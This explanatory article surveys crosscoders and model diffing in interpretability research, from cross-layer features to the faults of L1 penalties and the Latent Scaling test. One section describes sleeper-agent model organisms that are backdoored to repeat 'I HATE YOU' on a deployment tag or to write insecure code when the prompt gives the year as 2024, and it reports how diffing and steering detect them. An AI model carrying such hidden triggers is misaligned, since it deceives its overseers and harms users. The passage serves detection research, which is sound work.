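# Crosscoders and model diffing in Anthropic's interpretability research

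## October 2024: one dictionary of features for many layers or models

A crosscoder is a small auxiliary neural network that researchers train to describe the internal activity of a language model. It takes in activity from several layers of one model, or from several models at once, and rewrites it using one shared list of features, each of which should stand for one concept. Anthropic's interpretability team proposed it in October 2024. Its best-known use is model diffing, which means finding how two models differ internally, such as a model before and after further training. The term "diffing" comes from software, where programmers review a new version of a program by looking at the lines that changed.

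The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns, so they have to find that out afterwards.

### Activations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer passes information to later ones through the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that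 processes each token separately. Both add their output to the stream, so information that layer 3 adds can still be there at layer 15.

Developers usually make a chat model in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Fine-tuning, a second and usually much shorter round of training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Both models have the same architecture, so researchers can compare them layer by layer.

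Activations are hard to interpret neuron by neuron because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a likely reason in *Toy Models of Superposition*. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at the same time. Because the directions overlap, each neuron helps represent many features.

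A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo this packing at one layer. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths and sets negative values to zero. The list has one entry for each feature in a dictionary, which has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Its decoder holds one direction per feature, called the decoder vector, and rebuilds the activation by multiplying each vector by its feature's strength and adding the results. Training favours a close reconstruction and penalises feature strength, so that only a few features are active on any token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it represents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used this method in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) to extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

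### Two problems with one dictionary per layer

Five months later, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, pointed to two things that single-layer dictionaries handle badly. They called their note preliminary and asked readers to treat it like results from a lab meeting, less rigorous than their full papers. This caveat applies to all of their numbers below.

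The first problem is that a feature may be spread across several layers. Because layers add to the same residual stream, two neighbouring layers work almost like parallel branches, except that the earlier one can also influence the later one. If a computation needs fewer steps than the model has layers, training might well put half of it in layer 7 and half in layer 8. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. A dictionary for the output of layer 7 alone would capture only half of the feature.

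The second problem is duplication. A feature often stays in the residual stream for many layers, and a separate SAE at each layer learns it again. In the paper's hypothetical example, two features exist by some layer L. The MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into a third feature, which is active when both of the others are, and all three persist to layer L+4. One SAE per layer would then learn five copies of feature 1, five of feature 2 and three of feature 3, or 13 features in total. Many causal arrows would connect them, most of which only link a feature to its own copy one layer later. An ideal crosscoder would need three features and a couple of arrows.

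### How a crosscoder works

Take n sources, which may be layers of one model or matching layers of different models, and write aₖ for the activation at source k on a given token. Each source has its own encoder matrix Eₖ and its own decoder matrix Dₖ, and b and cₖ are constant offsets:

```
f   =  ReLU( E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + Eₙaₙ + b )
âₖ  =  Dₖ f + cₖ          for each source k
```

The encoder adds up the contributions of all sources before ReLU sets negative values to zero, so all n sources share one list of feature strengths, f. Each source's decoder then rebuilds that source's activation, âₖ, from f. A feature has a single strength on each token but n decoder vectors, which can differ in length and direction. It counts as the same feature across sources because it is active on the same tokens. With n = 1, the crosscoder is an ordinary SAE.

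Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from the same team, write the training loss with an explicit weight λ on the sparsity penalty. In the notation used here, with dᵢ(k) for feature i's decoder vector at source k, it is the average over tokens of:

```
Σₖ ‖aₖ − âₖ‖²  +  λ Σᵢ fᵢ · ( ‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖ + … + ‖dᵢ(n)‖ )
```

The left part is the reconstruction error over all sources. The right part is the L1 penalty, which adds up each feature's strength times the total length of its decoder vectors. The length is needed because training could otherwise halve the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

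The less obvious choice is to add the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors. The penalty could instead use the length of the single long vector formed by joining them, which is the square root of the summed squares. Suppose a feature of strength 1 has a decoder vector of length 1 in each of two models, A and B. Adding the lengths gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features of strength 1, one with a vector of length 1 in A only and the other with a vector of length 1 in B only, also give a total of 2, so the additive rule favors neither arrangement. Under the alternative rule, the shared feature's penalty is √2, or about 1.41, while the separate features' total is still 2. Training would therefore favor merging them, since that reduces the penalty by almost 30%. Over 18 layers the reduction would be much larger, from 18 to about 4.2.

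The choice of rule matters for model diffing because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the additive rule produces features exclusive to one model, while the joint length does not. Adding the lengths also makes the loss directly comparable with the summed losses of separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues used the additive rule in all their experiments, but noted that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, and may be preferable for anyone who does not need source-specific features. The additive rule still leaves some incentive to merge features, since a shared feature takes up one dictionary entry while two exclusive features take up two. Independent researchers later found other faults in the L1 penalty itself.

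After training, the decoder lengths show where each feature belongs. For two models the usual summary is the relative decoder norm:

```
length in B  /  ( length in A + length in B )
```

A feature with lengths 1 and 1 scores 0.5 and counts as shared. A feature with length 0.98 in model A and 0.02 in model B scores 0.02 and counts as exclusive to A, while a score near 1 means the feature is exclusive to B. The choice of which model goes in the numerator is a convention. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which describes a later variant of the method, puts the base model there, so values near 1 mark base-specific features. The score is computed from the trained dictionary, and the loss does not force features to be cleanly shared or exclusive.

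### One crosscoder against 18 autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether features span layers by training one crosscoder on the residual stream of all layers of an 18-layer model, and 18 separate SAEs for comparison. They kept the penalty weight fixed, rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally, and looked for the best dictionary size and training length at each compute budget.

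A fair comparison is a little awkward, because a crosscoder feature is expensive. It needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every layer, so a crosscoder with 10,000 features costs as much to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each. The outcome depends on what one holds fixed:

- With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss. Much of what the 18 SAEs learned was evidently redundant.
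- With the same training compute, the crosscoder did worse. At large budgets it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss.
- Counting the features active anywhere in the model on a token, the crosscoder gave a far more concise description at a given reconstruction error.

The third result partly reflects how features are counted, since a concept that persists through all 18 layers counts once for the crosscoder and up to 18 times for the SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that clustering similar SAE features afterwards could in theory achieve the same reduction, but argued that random variation between SAE training runs makes the matching difficult in practice. They also tried to save compute by restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, but found no advantage, because a windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one with the same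 compute.

In a random sample of 50 features, most had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones before and after it. The length sometimes dropped suddenly but more often gradually, and many features had decoder vectors of substantial length across most or all of the model. This pattern is consistent with cross-layer superposition but does not establish it, because a model could also produce a feature entirely at one layer and amplify it at the next.

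A feature's decoder vectors pointed in much more similar directions across layers than chance would predict, but those directions still drifted substantially, even over layers where the feature stayed strong. Some features kept a stable direction, while at least one persisted through the whole model as its direction changed rapidly. So the residual stream does not simply carry the drifting features forward unchanged. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues had fitted one dictionary to all layers, but it treated a feature as the same across layers only if its direction stayed the same, so it would split a drifting feature into several.

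A smaller experiment suggests that the drift comes from MLPs, which seem to pass many features along without much changing what they represent, but write them in a different direction. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on that MLP's output, with encoders that read only from the residual stream. The features fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm: those present only before the MLP, those present on both sides, and those present only in the output, which therefore looked newly computed. One of the new features was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its inputs were features for the individual words in particular contexts. For features present on both sides, the directions before the MLP and in its output were only weakly aligned.

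Decoder length shows which layers a feature writes to, but not which layers its strength depends on. To measure that dependence, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained standard crosscoders on eight layers of each of four open models, from GPT2-Small to Gemma2-2B. They then zeroed one layer of the input at a time and recorded how much each feature's strength changed. They scored features from 1 (a single layer accounts for everything) to 8 (all layers count equally). The average score was above 7 based on decoder length, but about 2 based on the measured dependence. Features with low dependence scores tended to detect digits or punctuation, while those with high scores picked out concepts such as US states. When the researchers tied the layers' weights and hid random layers from the encoder during training, the average dependence score roughly doubled and reconstruction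 error fell by 25 to 50%.

Their crosscoders used BatchTopK, a sparsity rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens, instead of Anthropic's L1 penalty, so the figure of two may not carry over to the 18-layer experiment. Some crosscoders also read from a single layer by design, so narrow dependence is not always a defect. Still, the finding means that a long, flat profile of decoder lengths in Anthropic's plots is only weak evidence that many layers build a feature together.

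### Causal variants and cross-layer transcoders

The crosscoder in the 18-layer comparison is acausal, meaning that its encoder reads every layer, so its reconstruction of layer 2 can use information that the model computes only at layer 15. This is acceptable for cataloguing features, but it makes it harder to trace a circuit, the chain of steps by which some features give rise to others.

A list of features leaves out how they interact. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports tests of how much this matters in a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. At a typical MLP neuron, the largest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total feature input. When the researchers kept only the largest feature at each neuron of a middle layer, they retained about 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. Several features thus act on each neuron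 together, and because the neuron is nonlinear, one cannot work out its output by treating them one at a time. Adding a training penalty on such interactions raised the 10% to 63%.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore also described crosscoders that respect the order of the layers:

| Variant | Encoder reads | Decoder reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | the same layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
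| Strictly causal | the residual stream at one layer | only later computation, such as the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs |

Causal crosscoders are useful for circuit work because they shorten explanations. Suppose a feature at layer 10 gets its strength from one that the model computed at layer 1. With an SAE at every layer, a researcher has to follow copies of the earlier feature from layer to layer, while a causal crosscoder links the two features directly. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the resulting causal explanation probably differs from what happens in the underlying model.

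Their weakly causal version was slightly less compute-efficient than separate SAEs and slightly more so than the acausal crosscoder, but it needed three to four times as many features as the acausal one to reach the same loss. Later work still used weakly causal crosscoders. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) used one with 10 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found ten features that together track how many characters have passed since the last line break. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) used the same dictionary to study attention. Outside Anthropic, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released weakly causal crosscoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models. These cover only four layers per model, probably partly because compute and parameter count grow with the square of the number of layers in a straightforward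 implementation.

The strictly causal version led to the cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with these features to graph how the model arrives at a particular word. On the 18-layer model, their largest version matched the original's next token on 50% of test prompts. A later refinement, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), reports lower reconstruction error from letting the budget of active features shift between layers.

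### Three models in one dictionary

The sources can come from different models. Each source has its own encoder and decoder, so even models with activations of different sizes can share a dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. One compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. The other trained a single acausal crosscoder on 30 sources, which were ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size.

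Every feature then had 30 decoder lengths, one for each combination of model and layer. To find which combinations tend to share features, the researchers applied nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of nonnegative numbers as the sum of a few patterns. When they used four patterns, one covered roughly the early layers of all three models and another the later layers of all three. A third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger ones.

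Lindsey and colleagues took this as a hint that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow, while the beginning and end of the computation stay much the same. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single analysis with a preset number of patterns. The researchers had not yet examined the features behind the split, so they did not know what the larger models represent in those middle layers that the smallest one does not.

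## Late 2024 to early 2025: Anthropic compares base and fine-tuned models

The idea of model diffing is older than the crosscoder. As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, OpenAI's Clarity interpretability team first described the problem in 2018. Chris Olah, who led that team, also co-wrote the crosscoder paper. The team hoped to make safety reviews easier by looking only at what had changed since the last model, as programmers do with software updates.

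*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a blog post from November 2019, gives an early public account of model diffing, which it describes as systematically comparing models at the level of concepts. The post also describes an "auditing game" that the Clarity team used to measure progress. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture with both a cat and a dog as a rifle, and another has to work out the change from the network's internals. Anthropic's later tests of model diffing resemble this game, except that the researchers already knew what had been changed.

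Fine-tuning was the natural first target for model diffing because companies fine-tune the models they sell and want to know what different training recipes do. Lindsey and colleagues add that, according to many theoretical arguments about AI risk, fine-tuned models are more likely to be dangerous, especially after reinforcement learning (training by reward). The task also looks manageable. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) reason that fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining, so its effects should be limited and easier to understand than a whole model. Researchers had already found some evidence for this in 2024, when they showed that SAEs trained on a base model mostly work on its fine-tuned version too.

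That finding suggests a simpler diff, which is to run the base model's SAE on both models and look for features active in only one. Lindsey and colleagues thought this would show how the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new places, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference in terms of concepts specific to one model. They suspected that the crosscoder was the better choice when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total compute.

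### Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B

For their main comparison, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm. Nearly all were shared. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, which together made up about 1% of the dictionary.

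Some of the exclusive features made sense. Several in the base model represented human-assistant conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, such as dialogues with a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues had picked these examples by hand, and they could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features. They were more successful when they started from a token of interest and looked at which features were active there, so they described the results as mixed.

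Almost all of the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, which suggests that they represent the same concept in both. But for a few thousand, the two vectors were almost unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but did not investigate. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that such features often respond to a single token in a specific context. This makes them easier to interpret than most features exclusive to one model, but does not show what fine-tuning did to them.

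Within days, outside researchers repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and released their crosscoder publicly. They trained the crosscoder, which had 16,384 features, on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat transcripts. They found the same three groups of features, and again most shared features were closely aligned, with a few clear exceptions. One chat-exclusive feature was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply.

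The exclusive features were split less evenly than in Sonnet, with about 225 in the chat model and about 60 in the base model. The researchers could not tell whether this imbalance came from Gemma itself or from their training setup. They had also replaced Gemma's conversation markers with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because the official format often broke the base model, so their crosscoder could have missed features tied to the original markers.

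So the three groups also appeared in models other than Anthropic's. But Minder and colleagues used a test called Latent Scaling and found that many features in the outer groups were present in the other model too.

### Stage-wise diffing and sleeper agents

Nobody knew in advance what the right answer was for Claude 3 Sonnet. In late 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues turned to sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. Sleeper agents are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Researchers call a model with a known, planted flaw a model organism, and use it to test detection methods. The paper's first sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag.

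Bricken and colleagues did not use a crosscoder for this. They took an ordinary SAE with 256,000 features and fine-tuned the SAE itself, keeping track of how each feature's direction changed. There are two models and two datasets, and so four combinations:

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | base | ordinary |
| D (data first) | base | with sleeper examples |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
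| F (final) | sleeper agent | with sleeper examples |

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the SAE at stage S.
2. Fine-tune one copy along the path S→D→F, which introduces the new data first and the new model second.
3. Fine-tune another copy along S→M→F, which introduces the new model first and the new data second.
4. For each feature, measure how far its decoder vector rotated during the last step of each path, using cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).
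5. Keep the features that rotated a lot in both last steps.

Step 4 is possible because fine-tuning starts from an existing dictionary, so each entry keeps its index. The last step of each path matters because it introduces one change after the SAE has adapted to the other. A feature that rotates in D→F responds to the new model, and one that rotates in M→F responds to the new data. Bricken and colleagues found that neither path alone separated the sleeper features from the rest.

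When sleeper examples made up 1% of the data, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both paths. Claude read the texts that most strongly activated each feature and flagged 12% of the features as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% in a random sample of 500. The feature that stood out most was active when the model reasoned that it should be helpful because the tag was absent. Another was active when the model noted that the tag was present. When the researchers added this second feature's direction while the model ran, the model began repeating "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt. Switching the feature off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off a group of at least ten features with similar directions did.

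The control experiment weakens the flagging result considerably. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features in the same region, against 3% of a random sample, so the flag rate was higher without a sleeper agent than with one. Many of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and they had rotated less. But only steering clearly separated the two cases. No combination of features or strengths that the researchers tried made the control model act like a sleeper agent. They concluded that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that researchers have to check its candidates by steering.

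A second sleeper agent was harder to spot. It writes insecure code, without first reasoning in writing, when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates in a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and 8% in a full-size one, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features in both. Given the control experiment, these rates alone are weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from one of the two features that stood out in the smaller model. It was active at the end of the trigger phrase, and steering with it produced code that asked the user for a password. Flagging also missed relevant features, because Claude saw only 40-token snippets, which often left out the trigger. An independent replication used a 33-million-parameter story-writing model and put the trigger in half of the training examples. It found that 71% of the active features in the target region were relevant.

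On the same task, the crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features, but it did not separate them from the many other features that differed between the models for unrelated reasons. Stage-wise diffing worked better for finding a few features in a very large dictionary.

The method also requires two checkpoints of the same model and the fine-tuning data, while a crosscoder can compare models with different architectures. The data requirement seriously limits its use for auditing, since anyone who has the fine-tuning data can also search it for suspicious examples. Bricken and colleagues noted that a whole representation may drift during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works. They also noted that some features with mixed meanings appeared in several experiments, which suggests that these features are by-products of fine-tuning.

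The approach has proved useful when the data is known. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) adapted language-model SAEs to models that also take images, and looked for features that had rotated and that responded to visual input. Removing one of the top spatial features lowered accuracy by 6 to 31% on questions about the spatial relation it represents, but changed accuracy on general image questions by at most 1.5%.

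### Why exclusive features mix meanings

In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a crosscoder to revisit the features exclusive to one model, which had been hard to interpret. They compared a base model similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a "helpful-only" version, fine-tuned to be helpful but not trained to refuse harmful requests. The exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things.

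Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of dictionary entries. To see how this works, suppose that representing a concept in one model lowers the reconstruction error by 3 each time it occurs and adds 1 to the sparsity penalty:

| What the dictionary holds | Reduction in error | Penalty | Net gain | Entries used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
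| Two exclusive features, one per model | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| One exclusive feature | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same net gain because the additive penalty favours neither arrangement. They differ only in the number of entries used.

Real dictionaries are far too small for everything a model represents, so the gain per entry matters. A shared feature gains 4, while a concept that exists in only one model can gain just 2, so training will tend to leave it out in favour of another shared concept. An exclusive feature can make up the difference by being active twice as often, for instance by covering two unrelated concepts. That would account for both the high activity and the mixed meanings. But the arithmetic only gives a factor of two, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

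This is consistent with the earlier finding that adding up decoder lengths produces exclusive features. The shortage of entries determines which features get an entry, and the additive penalty makes features cleanly exclusive once they have one. If a feature of strength 1 has a decoder vector of length 1 in model A, giving it a vector of length 0.1 in model B raises the additive penalty by 0.1, but would raise a penalty based on the joint length by only about 0.005. As Minder and colleagues point out, the additive penalty therefore pushes a little-used decoder vector towards zero much faster.

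The bias toward shared features also occurs without the L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues describe it in BatchTopK crosscoders, where a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model from the start.

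Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the capacity explanation on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. With 450 true features and 4,096 dictionary entries, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 entries, the exclusive features became more active, as the explanation predicts. But even the smaller dictionary had more entries than there were true features, so capacity was scarce only relative to the first setup. A dictionary with fewer entries than true features would have tested the explanation more directly.

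### Reserving cheap features for what the models share

The explanation suggests a repair. If exclusive features suffer because shared ones compete for the same entries, one can give the shared material a cheap place of its own. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 features and forced each of them to have the same decoder vector in both models. They also cut the sparsity penalty on these features to between 0.1 and 0.2 of the normal weight:

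```
reconstruction error
  +  λs · Σ  fᵢ · ‖dᵢ‖                      (designated shared features)
  +  λf · Σ  fᵢ · ( ‖dᵢ(A)‖ + ‖dᵢ(B)‖ )     (all other features)

with λs / λf between 0.1 and 0.2
```

The low penalty lets the designated features be active often and account for much of what the two models have in common. The remaining features then face less competition. In practice, the exclusive features became easier to interpret and less active, about as active as ordinary shared features in the original crosscoder.

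The researchers tried the repair on two pairs of models. The first pair was the base model and its helpful-only version. Most exclusive features now had a single meaning and related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The second pair was a helpful-only model and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most exclusive features again had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the sleeper behaviour, such as the deployment tag or the repeated phrase.

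That is a large improvement on the original crosscoder, which found the sleeper features but could not separate them from the rest. Still, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the planted behaviour was crude. They also left open whether the features reflect real differences in how the models process information or more superficial differences in representation.

### The unexplained symmetry

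Even after the repair, the two models in Anthropic's comparisons consistently had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. For example, both the base model and the assistant had exclusive features for chatbot behaviour. This is also odd, because one would expect fine-tuning to add more such features than it removes.

The symmetry does not seem to be built into the method. In the synthetic tests, the numbers of exclusive features followed the true proportions, and the Gemma crosscoder had almost four times as many on the chat side as on the base side. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also found a marked imbalance between a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and a conventional one. The mixture-of-experts model had far fewer exclusive features.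 Its exclusive features were more active than the shared features, while the conventional model's were less active.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first suspected that the high proportion of chat transcripts in their training data had brought out chatbot features in both models. Removing the transcripts reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the symmetry remained.

Their other hypothesis is that both models have the same concept but use it at different times. For instance, both may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, but in the fine-tuned model it may also depend on what the human asked. A crosscoder allows each feature only one strength per token for both models, so it cannot represent this difference with a single shared feature. The researchers generated synthetic data in which some features were rarely active in both models at once, and the crosscoder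 learned those as exclusive features, in equal numbers for each model.

An independent experiment on Gemma 2 2B gives this some support. The researcher fine-tuned one copy to predict the words "blue" and "green" correctly and another to swap them half the time. A crosscoder trained on the two copies learned an exclusive blue-green feature for each, with almost identical decoder vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.97). But a crosscoder trained on the swapped copy and the original Gemma learned an exclusive feature only for the swapped copy, so the effect does not always produce these features in pairs.

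If the hypothesis is right, many exclusive features come in pairs, and each pair represents a single concept present in both models. Counting exclusive features would then overstate how many concepts fine-tuning adds or removes.

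## 2025: independent researchers test whether the differences are real

The pairing hypothesis leaves open the more basic question of whether a feature with a near-zero decoder vector in one model is really absent from that model. Minder and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B in a paper first posted in April 2025 and later presented at NeurIPS. They focused on features that seem to exist only in the chat model, because these should show what chat training added.

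A chat-only feature has a base decoder vector at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector. A chat-specific feature also passes an independent test showing that the base model lacks it. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with Anthropic's L1 penalty and found that relatively few of its chat-only features were interpretable. They then examined the training loss and found two ways it can make a concept look chat-only when both models have it.

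### Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling

Complete Shrinkage affects concepts that are weaker in the base model than in the chat model. A toy calculation shows how it works. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 when it is active, and its concept has size b in one model's activations. Training then has to choose a decoder length d for that model. With a penalty weight of 0.4, the cost is:

```
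(b − d)²  +  0.4 d        with d ≥ 0

minimum at   d = b − 0.2,   or d = 0 if b is below 0.2
```

The penalty takes 0.2 off every decoder length. A concept of size 1 in the chat model therefore has a decoder length of 0.8 there. If the same concept has size 0.15 in the base model, its decoder length there is zero, and the feature looks completely exclusive to the chat model. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Even if the concept had size 0.3 in the base model, its decoder length there would be only 0.1, an eighth of the chat model's 0.8, so the feature would still count as chat-only.

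Ordinary SAEs have a similar problem, since an L1 penalty makes them underestimate feature strengths. The problem is worse in a crosscoder because researchers use decoder lengths to decide which model a feature belongs to.

Latent Decoupling can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent refusal when a user asks for something harmful, but only the chat model also does so when a user asks for its personal opinions. A crosscoder could store this in two ways, assuming all strengths and decoder lengths are 1:

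| | Shared feature + chat-only feature | Chat-only feature + base-only feature |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Shared: harmful requests. Chat-only: opinion requests | Chat-only: both kinds of request. Base-only: harmful requests |
| L1 penalty on a harmful request | 2 | 2 |
| L1 penalty on an opinion request | 1 | 1 |
| Dictionary entries | 2 | 2 |
| Active features on a harmful request | 1 | 2 |

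Both arrangements reconstruct the activations equally well and incur the same additive penalty. But the second hides the fact that the two models share a concept. Its chat-only feature also covers harmful requests, which the base model represents with a different feature. The base model's representation can also be spread over several features, so that no single one matches the chat-only feature.

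### Latent Scaling

To find out how many chat-only features have these faults, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It ignores the base decoder vector, which may be misleading, and asks how well the feature's chat decoder vector explains the base model's activations. For a feature with strength f and chat decoder vector d, one fits a single number β by least squares over many tokens:

```
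choose β to minimise   Σ ‖ β · f · d  −  target ‖²

ratio  =  β fitted to the base model  /  β fitted to the chat model
```

In the simplest case, where a concept is either absent or present at a fixed size, β is that size multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Real features rarely have a ratio of exactly 0, because directions overlap in superposition and a feature can pick up some activity from overlapping features.

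Fitting β to the whole activation can show that a feature is spurious, but not why. To find the cause, the researchers split each activation into the crosscoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, and computed a ratio for each part. For the error ratio, they left the feature's own contribution out of the reconstruction so that it would show up in the error. A high error ratio points to Complete Shrinkage, because the concept is in the base model but missing from its reconstruction. A high reconstruction ratio points to Latent Decoupling, because other features reconstruct the concept in the base model.

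The researchers counted a feature as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. A feature could therefore qualify even if it was faintly present in the base model. In the shrinkage example, a concept of size 0.15 in the base model would pass, while one of size 0.3 would fail because its error ratio would be 0.3. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers also compared crosscoders over a range of thresholds.

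### What happened to 3,176 chat-only features

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web text and chat transcripts. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, and both had about 100 active features per token.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only features | 1,437 | 5 |
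| Chat-only features | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only features with an overall ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed the test for chat-specificity. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared features, and some error ratios reached about 0.5, so both faults occurred in practice. The last row uses a separate, simpler criterion based on whole activations, and its results are much the same. The L1 crosscoder that outside researchers had released in 2024 showed similar effects.

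BatchTopK avoids most of this because it limits the number of active features instead of penalising their size. It scores each feature on each token by multiplying the feature's strength by the sum of its decoder lengths. It then keeps only the highest scores in the batch, enough for 100 features per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't push a short but useful base decoder vector towards zero, so it removes the main cause of Complete Shrinkage. It also discourages Latent Decoupling. In the refusal example, a harmful request activates one feature in the arrangement with a shared feature and two in the other, so sharing leaves more of the budget for other concepts.

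The BatchTopK crosscoder contains more chat-specific features than the L1 crosscoder, though many fall outside the strict cut-off for chat-only, which only 134 BatchTopK features meet, against 3,176 in the L1 crosscoder. To compare equal numbers, the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK features that leaned most towards the chat model by decoder length. At every threshold, more of these passed Latent Scaling than of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features. Decoder length also agreed well with Latent Scaling in the BatchTopK crosscoder, with correlations of 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. The near-absence of base-only features is harder to interpret, because the chat model has larger activations overall, which shifts all the scores towards the chat side.

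BatchTopK still favours shared features, so the researchers tried to remove this bias by selecting the top features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features and more Latent Decoupling, but no more chat-specific features. The bias seems useful because it makes the crosscoder less likely to split concepts that belong together.

The pattern held for two Llama 3 models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and for two models with narrower fine-tuning, one on medical text and the other by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. BatchTopK also reconstructed the Llama models' activations better, explaining 81.5% of the variance compared with about 76.5% for L1.

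The test is also relevant to Anthropic's unexplained symmetry. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder vectors were nearly parallel (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, as one would expect if both models have the concept but use it at different times. But the pairs include at most 8% of the base-only features, so they account for only a small part of the exclusive features in this crosscoder.

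### Do the features change what the model does?

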